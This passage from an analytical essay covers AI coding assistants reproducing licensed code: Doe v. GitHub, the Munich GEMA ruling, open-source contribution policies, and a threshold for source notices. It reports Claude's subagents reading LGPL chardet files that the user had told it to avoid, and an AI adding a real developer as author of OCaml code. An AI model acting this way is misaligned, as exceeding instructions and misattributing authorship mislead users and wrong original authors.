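| Broken licence | A licence term that applied to the use, and a failure to meet it | Usually not | Contract claims remain |
| Removed information | Removal or alteration of information from a copy of the work | Yes | Dismissed, and the appeal failed |

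### How access and similarity prove copying

A copyright owner who sues for infringement must first prove that the defendant copied the work. The comments in the Ninth Circuit's *17.16 Compilation*, part of the model jury instructions for federal courts in the western United States, distinguish "copying" from "unlawful appropriation", which means taking too much protected expression. Owners seldom have direct evidence of copying, so they usually show that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable chance to see it, and that the two works share features that independent authors would be unlikely to produce.

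Without proof of access, the similarity has to be striking. Xu and colleagues borrowed this idea for their standard. A maker of video-editing software also used it in *Beijing Meishe Network Technology Co., Ltd. v. TikTok Inc* (2024), in the Northern District of California, alleging that "strikingly similar" code in TikTok's app proved copying.

The owner must then show that the works are substantially similar, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Hanagami v. Epic Games, Inc* (2023), a dispute over dance moves in a video game. The Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity* sets out a two-part test: an objective comparison of specific expressive elements, and a subjective judgement of whether an ordinary audience would find the works similar overall. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, methods or code dictated by its function, so a match with someone's FizzBuzz is unlikely to infringe. The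 commission function that OLMo-3-32B rewrote is a harder case. Its behaviour isn't protected, so an owner would have to argue that the table of cities and rates was original expression.

Independent creation defeats an infringement claim. A programmer who never saw the original can say so, and the owner then has to explain the resemblance some other way. A vendor whose model was trained on the code would find this defence hard to plead, because it had to copy the file to train on it and cannot easily deny access. It would have to argue that the model would have written the same lines anyway, which a test of counterfactual memorization checks. That argument would probably fail for a long function that includes the original's comments.

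The model's inability to recognise its source would not help much against an infringement claim. In *Three Boys Music v. Bolton*, a dispute over a pop song, the Ninth Circuit in 2000 upheld a verdict based on subconscious copying, so an author can infringe without remembering the original. But access to the original proves little by itself. In 2020, in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, the same court abandoned a rule under which strong evidence of access reduced the similarity an owner had to show. A file's presence in a training set of several hundred million files makes copying possible, but the owner still has to show that the output resembles that file.

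An assistant's user is in a less certain position because they may never have seen the original code. Courts have not settled whether the tool's access to that code counts as the user's own.

### The claims in *Doe v. GitHub*

In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and the OpenAI model behind it, Codex. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences and hoped to represent everyone in the same position. The Northern District of California's order in *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024) lists eight claims from an amended complaint, including removal of copyright information, breach of open-source licences, breach of contract by selling licensed material, unjust enrichment and negligence.

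The programmers' claims do not include copyright infringement. A claim under section 1202(b) is attractive in practice because a programmer can bring it without first registering the copyright, and because the statute sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. The programmers put the number of violations at tens of thousands or more, so even the minimum damages would total tens of millions of dollars.

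The programmers had two theories of how the notices disappeared. On the "input" theory, the companies copied the files and stripped the notices before training. On the "output" theory, Copilot dropped the notices as it produced the code. Their *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025) concedes that it is "not yet fully clear" how the companies did it, but argues that the effect is the same.

The *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025) argues that the programmers disproved their own case, because they obtained only short variations of their code, and only by typing that code into Copilot character for character. The argument relies on the difference between what a model can reproduce and what it tends to reproduce. If ordinary users never trigger the copying, the companies contend, the programmers have suffered no injury.

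Jon Tigar, the trial judge, at first let the section 1202(b) claim go ahead. The programmers then amended their complaint to add examples of Copilot's output. The companies argued for the first time that the section applies only to identical copies, and the examples were only nearly identical. Tigar dismissed the claim, allowed another attempt, and in June 2024 dismissed it for good. The contract claims survived, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reported.

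Other trial judges had rejected the identical-copy rule, and no appeals court whose rulings bind Tigar had settled the point. So in September 2024 he certified the question, allowing an appeal before the rest of the case was finished. The Ninth Circuit agreed in December to hear it, and the contract claims were put on hold.

### Does the copy have to be identical?

The programmers' best argument was that Congress knew how to require an identical copy, since other provisions of the DMCA use the phrase "identical copy", but had not done so in section 1202. They also warned that under Tigar's rule, someone could strip the author's name from a program, make one cosmetic change and escape liability. Copyright law has long refused to let plagiarists escape liability through "immaterial variations", a phrase the programmers took from a 1930 opinion by the judge Learned Hand.

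The companies did not defend the strict rule. GitHub and Microsoft treated it as a guide to whether anyone had removed a notice. They argued that a defendant whose version differs from the original has usually made a new or modified work, rather than tampered with the notice on a copy. OpenAI also argued that the statute requires actual removal. GitHub and Microsoft added that the programmers had identified no infringement that a missing notice was likely to cause or conceal.

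The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was more worried about other people who use works lawfully. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025) argues that the programmers' reading would create a "new, independent, right of attribution" that Congress never passed. Many lawful uses leave out the author's details, such as when a reviewer quotes a paragraph, a search engine shows a thumbnail of a photograph, or an engineer takes a program apart to build something compatible with it. If leaving out the notice were enough for a claim, owners could threaten all of these people with statutory damages, and many would pay to settle.

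The programmers answered that section 1202(b) applies only to people who know, or should know, that they are assisting infringement. Fair use also offers some protection. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about books used for training, the Northern District of California held that a removal claim fails if the copying was fair use, because there is then no infringement to assist. But a defendant may have to pay a lawyer before either protection helps, which is the EFF's point about settlements.

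Bersh (2026), in a *Stanford Law Review* note, proposed keeping the identical-copy rule for language models because removal is clear and technically avoidable when the match is exact. But a function recited with one variable renamed would then escape both the product filter and the law, although its author has lost just as much credit.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

Miller and Robertson (2026), in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies face skeptical*, reported that at the hearing on 11 February 2026 the judges doubted that the programmers had shown any harm, but gave no sign of their view on identical copies. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) described the judges as unsure where to draw the legal lines.

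On 16 September 2026, the court ruled in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the programmers could sue, which had looked like their weakest point, but that their claim failed under the statute. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote that they could sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. The claim failed because, the court held, Copilot by their own allegations creates new works "that never contained that information" rather than removing information from a copy of an existing work.

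Tigar asked how closely the output matched, whereas the appeals court asked whether anyone had removed a notice from a copy. The claim failed even though the complaint described some outputs as "essentially verbatim", so word-for-word recitation alone seems not to be enough for such a claim.

The court's account describes the technology largely correctly, because the model has no open file from which to remove a header. It describes the author's loss less well, because the user receives the author's lines without the author's name whether or not a header was removed.

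The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had supported the companies, acknowledges in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that a close resemblance may still give the programmers circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice, and that the ruling is not a blanket defence for generated code. Mullin (2026), writing for the EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls the outcome a big win for internet users and programmers.

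### What the ruling leaves open

The court declined to consider the input theory because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. Another plaintiff could still argue that a developer stripped licence headers from copies of files while preparing training data. That claim would at least concern files that once had headers, which someone may have deleted.

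The reasoning may also not protect coding agents that copy from their context. If an agent opens an LGPL file in the user's workspace and copies one of the file's functions into a new file without the header, the source is an existing copy with its notice attached. The Copilot case did not raise the question of whether leaving the header behind counts as removing it, but a defendant could no longer argue that the notice was never in the model's input.

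The Ninth Circuit's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, which may take a different view. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal judge in New York let claims over removed copyright information and infringing output survive an early motion to dismiss. Within the Ninth Circuit, PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the decision the day after it was issued, against music publishers who accuse the company of removing copyright information from song lyrics. The judge in that case had set a hearing for 21 October.

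The programmers argued in their brief that Copilot's duplication filter and code references prove the companies know it emits copies without notices. If courts accepted this argument, it could discourage disclosure. Knowledge is an element of a section 1202(b) claim, so a vendor that searches for matches would create evidence against itself that it could avoid by not searching. The Ninth Circuit's ruling reduces this risk, because knowledge is irrelevant if nobody removed a notice.

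The ruling changes nothing for infringement and broken licences. The contract claims can now go forward, and they are closer to most of the programmers' complaint, which is about code they published on the condition that people keep their names on it.

### What the European code of practice asks

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The code of practice published in July 2025 is a voluntary way to show that they meet this duty. Under its copyright chapter, companies that sign commit to use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For an open-source model, a warning in the documentation can replace the prohibition.

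The commitments apply whether the company builds the model into its own product or supplies it to someone else, so a model developer can't leave them entirely to the maker of the coding assistant. Signatories must also name a contact for copyright owners and accept their complaints, which gives a programmer who finds a recited function somewhere to report it.

None of this requires an assistant to name a source. The code is aimed at preventing "infringing" output, which resembles Copilot's Block setting more than its code references. But reciting MIT code with its notice attached complies with the licence, so a company could argue that supplying the notice is a safeguard too. The AI Act also requires a public summary of a model's training content, but the summary describes the data in broad terms and would not help anyone trace a function to its source.

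### Memorization as copying in Munich

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court went further and treated memorization itself as copying. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the whole training set. The court compared the lyrics with the output and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. It reasoned that the model's parameters must therefore contain the lyrics in a form from which they can be made perceptible again. The court held that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the parameters are only numbers and no part of them can be read as a lyric.

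European law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception can cover copies made while assembling training data. It held that the exception does not cover memorization, because retaining a whole lyric goes beyond extracting information from it. The court found that the output was a further infringement, and it held OpenAI responsible instead of the users because their prompts were so simple. GEMA lost one claim, over altered lyrics attributed to the wrong authors. The judgment was open to appeal when issued, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

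If other courts apply the same reasoning to code, an output filter will not be a complete defence, because blocking a recited function leaves the copy in the weights. A match would be weaker evidence of memorization for a short function than for long lyrics, because short functions are more likely to match by chance. A match would also not prove that the model learned the code from the claimant's own file. That may affect who is entitled to sue over code, though it hardly matters for lyrics because every copy has the same author.

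The Munich and San Francisco courts applied different laws to different claims, so their rulings do not strictly conflict, but their descriptions of the same process are hard to reconcile. The Munich court treated the model as containing the work and its output as a copy, while the San Francisco court treated the output as a new work that never carried a notice.

### What software projects ask of contributors

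Open-source projects must decide every day whether to accept code, so they cannot wait for the courts. Many rely on the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that contributors make by adding a "Signed-off-by" line to a change. They certify that they have the right to submit the code, and that they wrote it, based it on work under a suitable licence, or received it from someone who certified the same.

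A programmer who accepts an assistant's suggestion may be unable to certify this honestly. Projects have responded in different ways:

| Project | Rule on AI-generated code | What the contributor has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed, if a person reviews it and takes responsibility | The tool and model, in an "Assisted-by" line |
| NetBSD (May 2024) | Presumed "tainted", and barred without prior written approval from the core team | The use of AI, when asking for approval |
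| QEMU (June 2025) | Declined | Not applicable |
| Gentoo (April 2024) | Forbidden | Not applicable |

The Linux kernel's guide to coding assistants does not allow an AI agent to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can legally make the certification that the line represents. The person who signs must also check that the code meets the project's licensing requirements. The guide doesn't explain how to check this when the assistant hasn't said where the code came from.

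The QEMU project, which develops a hardware emulator, drew the opposite conclusion from the same certificate. When it adopted its policy, it considered the copyright and licence status of AI output too unsettled for contributors to certify with confidence. It still let them use AI for research or debugging, as long as none of the output went into the contribution. The NetBSD project, which develops a Unix-like operating system, already had a rule against tainted code, meaning code whose licence might not permit its use, and extended it to code generated by language models. Gentoo, a Linux distribution project, objected to AI output on quality and ethical grounds as well as copyright, so better provenance tools alone would not meet its objections.

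The bans depend on contributors' honesty, because a reviewer usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a short patch. They may also lead some contributors to keep quiet about their tools, so that reviewers know less than they would under the kernel's rule.

### Naming the tool and naming the source

An "Assisted-by" line discloses that a contributor used AI, but not which code, if any, the AI copied. A reviewer who sees the line may read the patch more carefully, or return to it later if that model turns out to recite a lot. But the line is the same whether the model composed the patch afresh or recited it from a GPL project, and it doesn't credit the original author.

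Naming the source would be useful whether a person or an AI copied the code. A contributor who copies a function by hand from another project should record the project, the author and the licence, so that a reviewer can check whether the licence is compatible with the kernel's. A code reference from Copilot contains much of this information, although the reference can be wrong.

Contributors could include such references with their patches, but only if they have them. A kernel developer whose assistant doesn't search for matching code can name the model correctly, review every line, sign the patch in good faith, and still submit someone else's function under the wrong name.

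## Deciding when an assistant should speak up

The argument that an assistant should tell users when its code may have a source rests on three premises:

1. The user would want to know that the code may be copied.
2. The assistant, or the product around it, has evidence that the user lacks.
3. Silence suggests that the code is free of conditions.

Each premise has exceptions, and they help determine when a notice is worth giving.

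### Who wants to know

In the 2021 study for GitHub, Ziegler said that as a user he wanted to be notified when code was copied. These notices are most useful before the code becomes part of a product, while it is still easy to replace.

Some users don't mind where their code comes from. In November 2025 the developer Joel Reymont submitted more than 13,000 lines of AI-written code to the compiler for the programming language OCaml because he wanted better debugging tools. In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, he wrote that he was "not concerned with how the sausage is made". The maintainers were concerned because they would have had to look after the code.

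The first premise is therefore stronger if it covers everyone with a stake in the code. A user can give up their own interest in being told that code is copied, but not the interests of the original author or the people who receive the product.

### What the chardet transcripts contained

Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of evidence. A model's memory of its sources is unreliable, but a coding agent's session record shows which files it opened. The dispute over chardet, a Python library whose maintainer replaced its copyleft code with a permissively licensed rewrite, shows how useful that record can be.

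Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, produced the new version with Claude. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates its release to 2 March and calls it a "ground-up" rewrite. When the original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected to the new licence, Blanchard replied that he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree". According to Corbet's *The relicensing of chardet* (2026), he had also told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code.

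Blanchard later reviewed the transcripts and published a fuller account, *chardet rewrite controversy*. He writes that on the first day, one of Claude's subagents (helper agents that work on part of a task) tried to explore the old repository, and he refused permission. He then directed Claude to three old files that he had written almost entirely himself. Two days later, subagents fetched two more files from GitHub without his asking and read them in full. One of these, `universaldetector.py`, had 567 lines, of which Git's records attribute 510 to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. By then Claude had already written the new detection engine, and the session dealt only with keeping the new version compatible with programs that used the old one.

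Blanchard's first statement was therefore incomplete, and the evidence was in his transcripts. If Claude had ended that session by listing the LGPL files its subagents had read, Blanchard could have discarded the compatibility code before the release and had it rewritten. He had told Claude not to look at the old code, so he would have wanted to know.

Claude's memory of chardet was less reliable. When Blanchard asked Claude to describe the old program without looking anything up, it explained much of the design correctly but left out several components. It also invented names such as `ME_ONE` for states that are plain numbers in the original. The description is good evidence that Claude trained on chardet, but a notice based on it would have contained false details.

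None of this settles whether the new version is legally a derivative of the old one. Blanchard argues that it is not, citing its different architecture and low similarity score. Willison (2026) quotes a comment by Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, in which he saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected expression that survived from the earlier versions. Blanchard has since moved chardet from MIT to 0BSD, a licence equivalent to the public domain.

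An assistant can speak up without resolving that disagreement. It can report which files it read and their licences, and leave the legal conclusion to people.

### What users take silence to mean

Vendors do not promise that unlabelled code is free of conditions. Sharma and colleagues found that the large vendors' indemnity terms make users responsible for scanning the output. But few users know how to judge the risk. Sharma and colleagues cite a survey of 574 developers in which only 68 had any formal training in copyright law or the legal side of code models, and only 16 of those got it from their employer.

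Many users may not think about licences, so silence leaves them uninformed more than it misleads them. Silence is more misleading in a product that normally labels matches, because users who have seen those labels will probably assume that unlabelled code was checked and no match was found. But the search might not have run, or the original might have been missing from the index. A product should therefore distinguish between "searched and found nothing" and "not searched".

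### When the notice names the wrong person

A false notice can harm someone who had nothing to do with the code. Reymont's OCaml submission is an example of misplaced credit, although the name may have been a genuine clue.

Claude wrote most of the submission over several days. OpenAI's Codex reviewed the work and wrote roughly the last tenth. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* reports that the new files listed Mark Shinwell of the trading firm Jane Street as an author. Shinwell contributes to OxCaml, an open-source version of OCaml that already had this kind of debugging support. Reymont's explanation, quoted in stein (2025), was, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it."

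A commenter in Reymont's forum thread called the submission "largely a copy of the work done in OxCaml" and pointed out that the submission and OxCaml lacked the same features, such as debugging information for objects. Shared gaps can be better evidence of copying than shared features, because the task requires the features but not the gaps. They are not conclusive, since two programmers may both put off the hardest parts.

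Reymont also had reason to check, because a forum member had told him about OxCaml's work in an earlier thread, *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, and suggested that he help with it instead of starting again. After he was accused of copying, Reymont asked an AI for an "attribution analysis". It reported substantial differences between his work and OxCaml's, but such an answer is only weak evidence of independence.

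Shinwell's name may have been an invention or a trace of the real source. Either way, an author line was a poor way to report it, because it made Shinwell appear to have contributed to the submission and gave the maintainers no link to any original code. Gabriel Scherer, the maintainer who closed the pull request, was concerned about the legal effect of software assigning copyright to real people. His other reasons for closing it included the size of the change and the lack of prior discussion of its design.

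An assistant can avoid this harm by deciding separately whether to warn the user and whether to name an author. Claude could have told Reymont that OxCaml already had the feature, that the new code might follow OxCaml's, and that he should compare the two before submitting. That advice would have been sound even if Claude had copied nothing. An assistant should name an author only when it has a match that someone can check.

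### Whose job the check is

Vendors have good reason to search for copies, since they can check an index of public code and a model cannot. But even if finding copies is the vendor's job, the result still has to reach the user in a useful form.

The model usually has context that a filter lacks, which may include the licence of the user's project, the files the model has read, and whether the user asked for a port of existing code. Hanmongkolchai (2025), in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*, notes that blocking matches does not work for open-source development, where programmers expect the assistant to reproduce the original code. A programmer repairing a file in a GPL project needs that project's code, but copying the same lines into a closed product could cause serious trouble.

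The product should search for copied code, and the assistant should explain the result. An assistant without a search tool can still say which files it read and that nobody has checked the rest.

### A threshold for giving notice

Most code is not copied, so a product that warned users at every faint suspicion would mostly interrupt them for nothing. Whether a notice is worthwhile depends on three quantities:

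- *p* is the chance that the code is copied, given all the evidence.
- *f* is the cost of a needless notice.
- *m* is the extra cost of staying silent about a real copy, compared with giving notice.

If the assistant gives notice, it imposes a needless cost only when the code is not copied, so the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *f*. If it stays silent, the average cost is *p* × *m*. Giving notice is therefore better when:

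(1 − *p*) × *f* < *p* × *m*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *f* ÷ (*f* + *m*)

Suppose an unnecessary notice wastes one minute and failing to disclose a copy wastes ten. The assistant should then speak up when the probability that its code is copied exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If failing to disclose a copy wastes 500 minutes, because a company later has to remove the function from a finished product, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

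Reading time is only part of *f*. A false warning may also lead a programmer to delete sound code, and it makes the next warning easier to ignore. That last effect grows with the number of false warnings, so developers cannot measure *f* once and keep the threshold fixed.

The harm from silence, *m*, should include the author's lost credit and any trouble for people who receive the code. If a vendor counted only the user's legal risk, it might put *m* near zero for code under the MIT licence, since a lawsuit over one function is unlikely. The assistant would then almost never credit authors who had asked only for credit. *m* should also be higher when more people receive the code. Users download chardet more than 130 million times a month, so a licensing mistake there would reach far more people than one in a private script.

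### What one flag is worth

To apply the threshold, a product has to turn a detector's flag into a probability that the code is copied. Suppose a detector catches 68% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of other functions, the rates Meeus and colleagues measured for a language model judging whether two functions behave alike. The table shows what that detector would do with 100,000 functions if copies were fairly rare or very rare.

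| | 1% of functions are copies | 0.1% of functions are copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copied functions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Copies the detector flags | 680 | 68 |
| Other functions it flags | 990 | 999 |
| Chance that a flagged function is copied | 41% | 6% |
| Chance that an unflagged function is copied | 0.33% | 0.03% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but a flag is much less likely to be correct when copies are very rare. With the 9% threshold, the assistant should notify the user in the first case but not in the second, where the user would see about 15 false alarms for every real copy.

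Before deciding whether to show a notice, a product can send the flagged functions to a slower search. If that search confirmed 90% of the real copies and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms, the second column would be left with about 61 copies and 50 false alarms, so a notice would be right 55% of the time. This assumes that the two tools make different mistakes. If both flag a common idiom as copied, the second search adds little.

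The 1% false-alarm rate must also apply to the whole search for matches to a function. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of comparisons and compared each new function with 100 candidates, it would wrongly flag about 63% of new functions, assuming independent errors.

With a threshold of 0.2%, which applies when silence is very harmful, even the unflagged functions in the first column are likely enough to be copies to warrant a warning. But a warning on every function would not help the user decide which ones to check. The assistant would do better to state once, for the whole project, that the detector misses about a third of copies, so that the company can arrange a more thorough scan before release.

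### Four hard cases

The next table applies the rule to four kinds of request. *p* is the chance that the code repeats a specific work, and time lost is in minutes.

| Case | *p* | *f* | *m* | Threshold | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 2% | 1 | 1 | 50% | Give no notice |
| Distinctive function under a permissive licence | 60% | 1 | 10 | 9% | Give notice and supply the credit |
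| Copyleft function in a closed product | 6% | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | Give notice and search further |
| Port that the user requested | Nearly 100% | 1 | 10 | 9% | Credit the source and explain its licence |

Boilerplate can match existing code closely without having an author to credit. In Ziegler's study, Copilot suggested the usual way to read a list from Wikipedia with BeautifulSoup, a library for extracting data from web pages. The closest training file used similar code on a different article and then did something else with the results. In the comparison of chardet's versions, Copydetect, a tool based on winnowing, gave its highest score, 59%, to a three-line file that starts the program. Almost any Python package might contain such a file.

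A product could exclude much of this automatically, and people seem to find most cases easy to classify. When Ziegler asked developers to help sort Copilot's matches and flag any they were unsure about, they flagged fewer than 10%.

For a distinctive function under a permissive licence, the user mainly needs the original notice. If the search has confirmed the source, the assistant can add that notice itself.

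The best-known example of an assistant copying copyleft code is the fast inverse square root, which an early Copilot reproduced. Hanmongkolchai notes that the routine comes from the video game Quake, released under the GPL, and that Copilot copied it in full, including the comments. The assistant should warn the user before such code goes into a closed-source product.

The user could then ask for a new implementation of the same mathematical method, but the same model may just reword the code it memorized. Hanmongkolchai tested an alternative based on "Chinese wall" reverse engineering, in which one team describes a program and another, which has never seen it, writes a replacement. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote instructions as comments, and Comma, a weaker model trained on openly licensed text and code, edited the code. The test used 105 code-editing problems with detailed descriptions. On its own,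 Comma succeeded in 9% of attempts, compared with 21% when it had Gemini's comments. Gemini alone succeeded in 58%.

That is a large loss of ability. The separation is also imperfect, because Gemini may know the copyleft code and put some of its details into the instructions, and Comma's training data may include files with the wrong licence. Hanmongkolchai does not claim that the method always meets the legal requirements.

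When a user requests a port, the assistant should help them credit the source, but it does not need to warn them that the code may have one. In December 2025 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a coding agent to write an OCaml version of JustHTML, a program that reads web pages. As Willison reports, Madhavapeddy judged that most of the architecture came from JustHTML and made its author, Emil Stenström, a joint holder of the new licence. Willison gave Stenström the same credit for a JavaScript port.

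Madhavapeddy also acknowledged that he had not traced the code back to an earlier project in Rust, and probably should have. Here an assistant could tell the user something they do not already know, by checking the source project's documentation and licence files for earlier authors and reporting any it finds.

### Wording the notice

A notice should separate a tool's findings from the model's guesses. The drafts below do this at three levels of confidence. Oakline and its author are invented.

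When a search has found a close match and the assistant has opened the original file:

> Lines 12–51 are nearly identical to `merge_spans` in Oakline (link), which has an MIT notice from D. Ruiz. That notice is now above the function. I haven't checked whether Oakline published the code first.

When a search has found similar code but no clear source:

> This function matched similar code in three projects (links), two under MIT and one under the GPL. It may come from one of them or from a source they share, but that is a guess. About four in ten flags like this one identify real copies, so I recommend comparing the code with these projects before release.

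When a detector has flagged the function but the search has found nothing:

> A search of public GitHub code indexed up to September found no matches. I'm guessing this code may resemble an existing GPL implementation, but the search did not confirm any project or author.

The last notice is worth giving only when silence would have serious consequences, as in a closed-source product. It does not name a project, because a wrong guess could send the user to the wrong author. The "four in ten" in the middle notice has to come from tests on similar code, and a coding assistant without such tests should leave the figure out.

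For files that an agent opened, the notice can state a fact without any probability. After the chardet session, it could have been:

> Read during this task: `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py` from chardet 6.0.0 (LGPL), both in full, before writing the compatibility code.

### Where to leave it

Every notice should appear in the assistant's reply, because the user reads it while deciding whether to keep the code. An unattended agent should put the notice in its final summary and in the pull request description, where reviewers will see it. A notice that is only a guess should stay in those places until someone has checked it.

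An assistant should also name a confirmed source in the code, either in a comment above the function or, if most of the file is copied, in a header. The attribution then stays with the code when someone moves it to another project, and it can include the licence notice that recipients need. Guesses should be left out of the code, because later readers will take a name in a header as a statement of authorship, as happened with Shinwell's name.

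The commit message, the note that a programmer records with each change, is a good place to explain how the code was adapted. It cannot replace the notice in the file, because someone who copies the file into another project does not copy the message with it.

Some programmers object to crediting AI in commit messages. Cockayne (2026), in *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit*, credits it in documentation and specifications instead, because the commit is where a person puts their name to the work. That objection does not apply to a line such as "adapted from Oakline, MIT licence", which credits the source of the code rather than the tool and leaves the person who signs the commit just as responsible for it.

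The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" line would be a poor place for a source credit, which would need its own field. The programmer Edwin Török warned in a reply to Madhavapeddy that kernel developers already use the line to list ordinary code-analysis tools as well as AI agents.

In *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code*, Madhavapeddy suggests recording in the OCaml code itself where AI was used. An agent would label files or functions, and a person could revise the labels later. In the forum discussion, one programmer preferred a system like REUSE, which records copyright and licence details in the same way for every programming language. Another suggested that the existing fields for copyright holders and licences might cover much of what people need to know.

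Those fields suit a confirmed source because licence-checking tools already read them. They have no obvious place for "may resemble GPL code", so an agent should leave an unconfirmed match as an open question in the pull request. Once a reviewer has compared the two pieces of code, someone can add the credit to the file, replace the function, or close the question as a false alarm.
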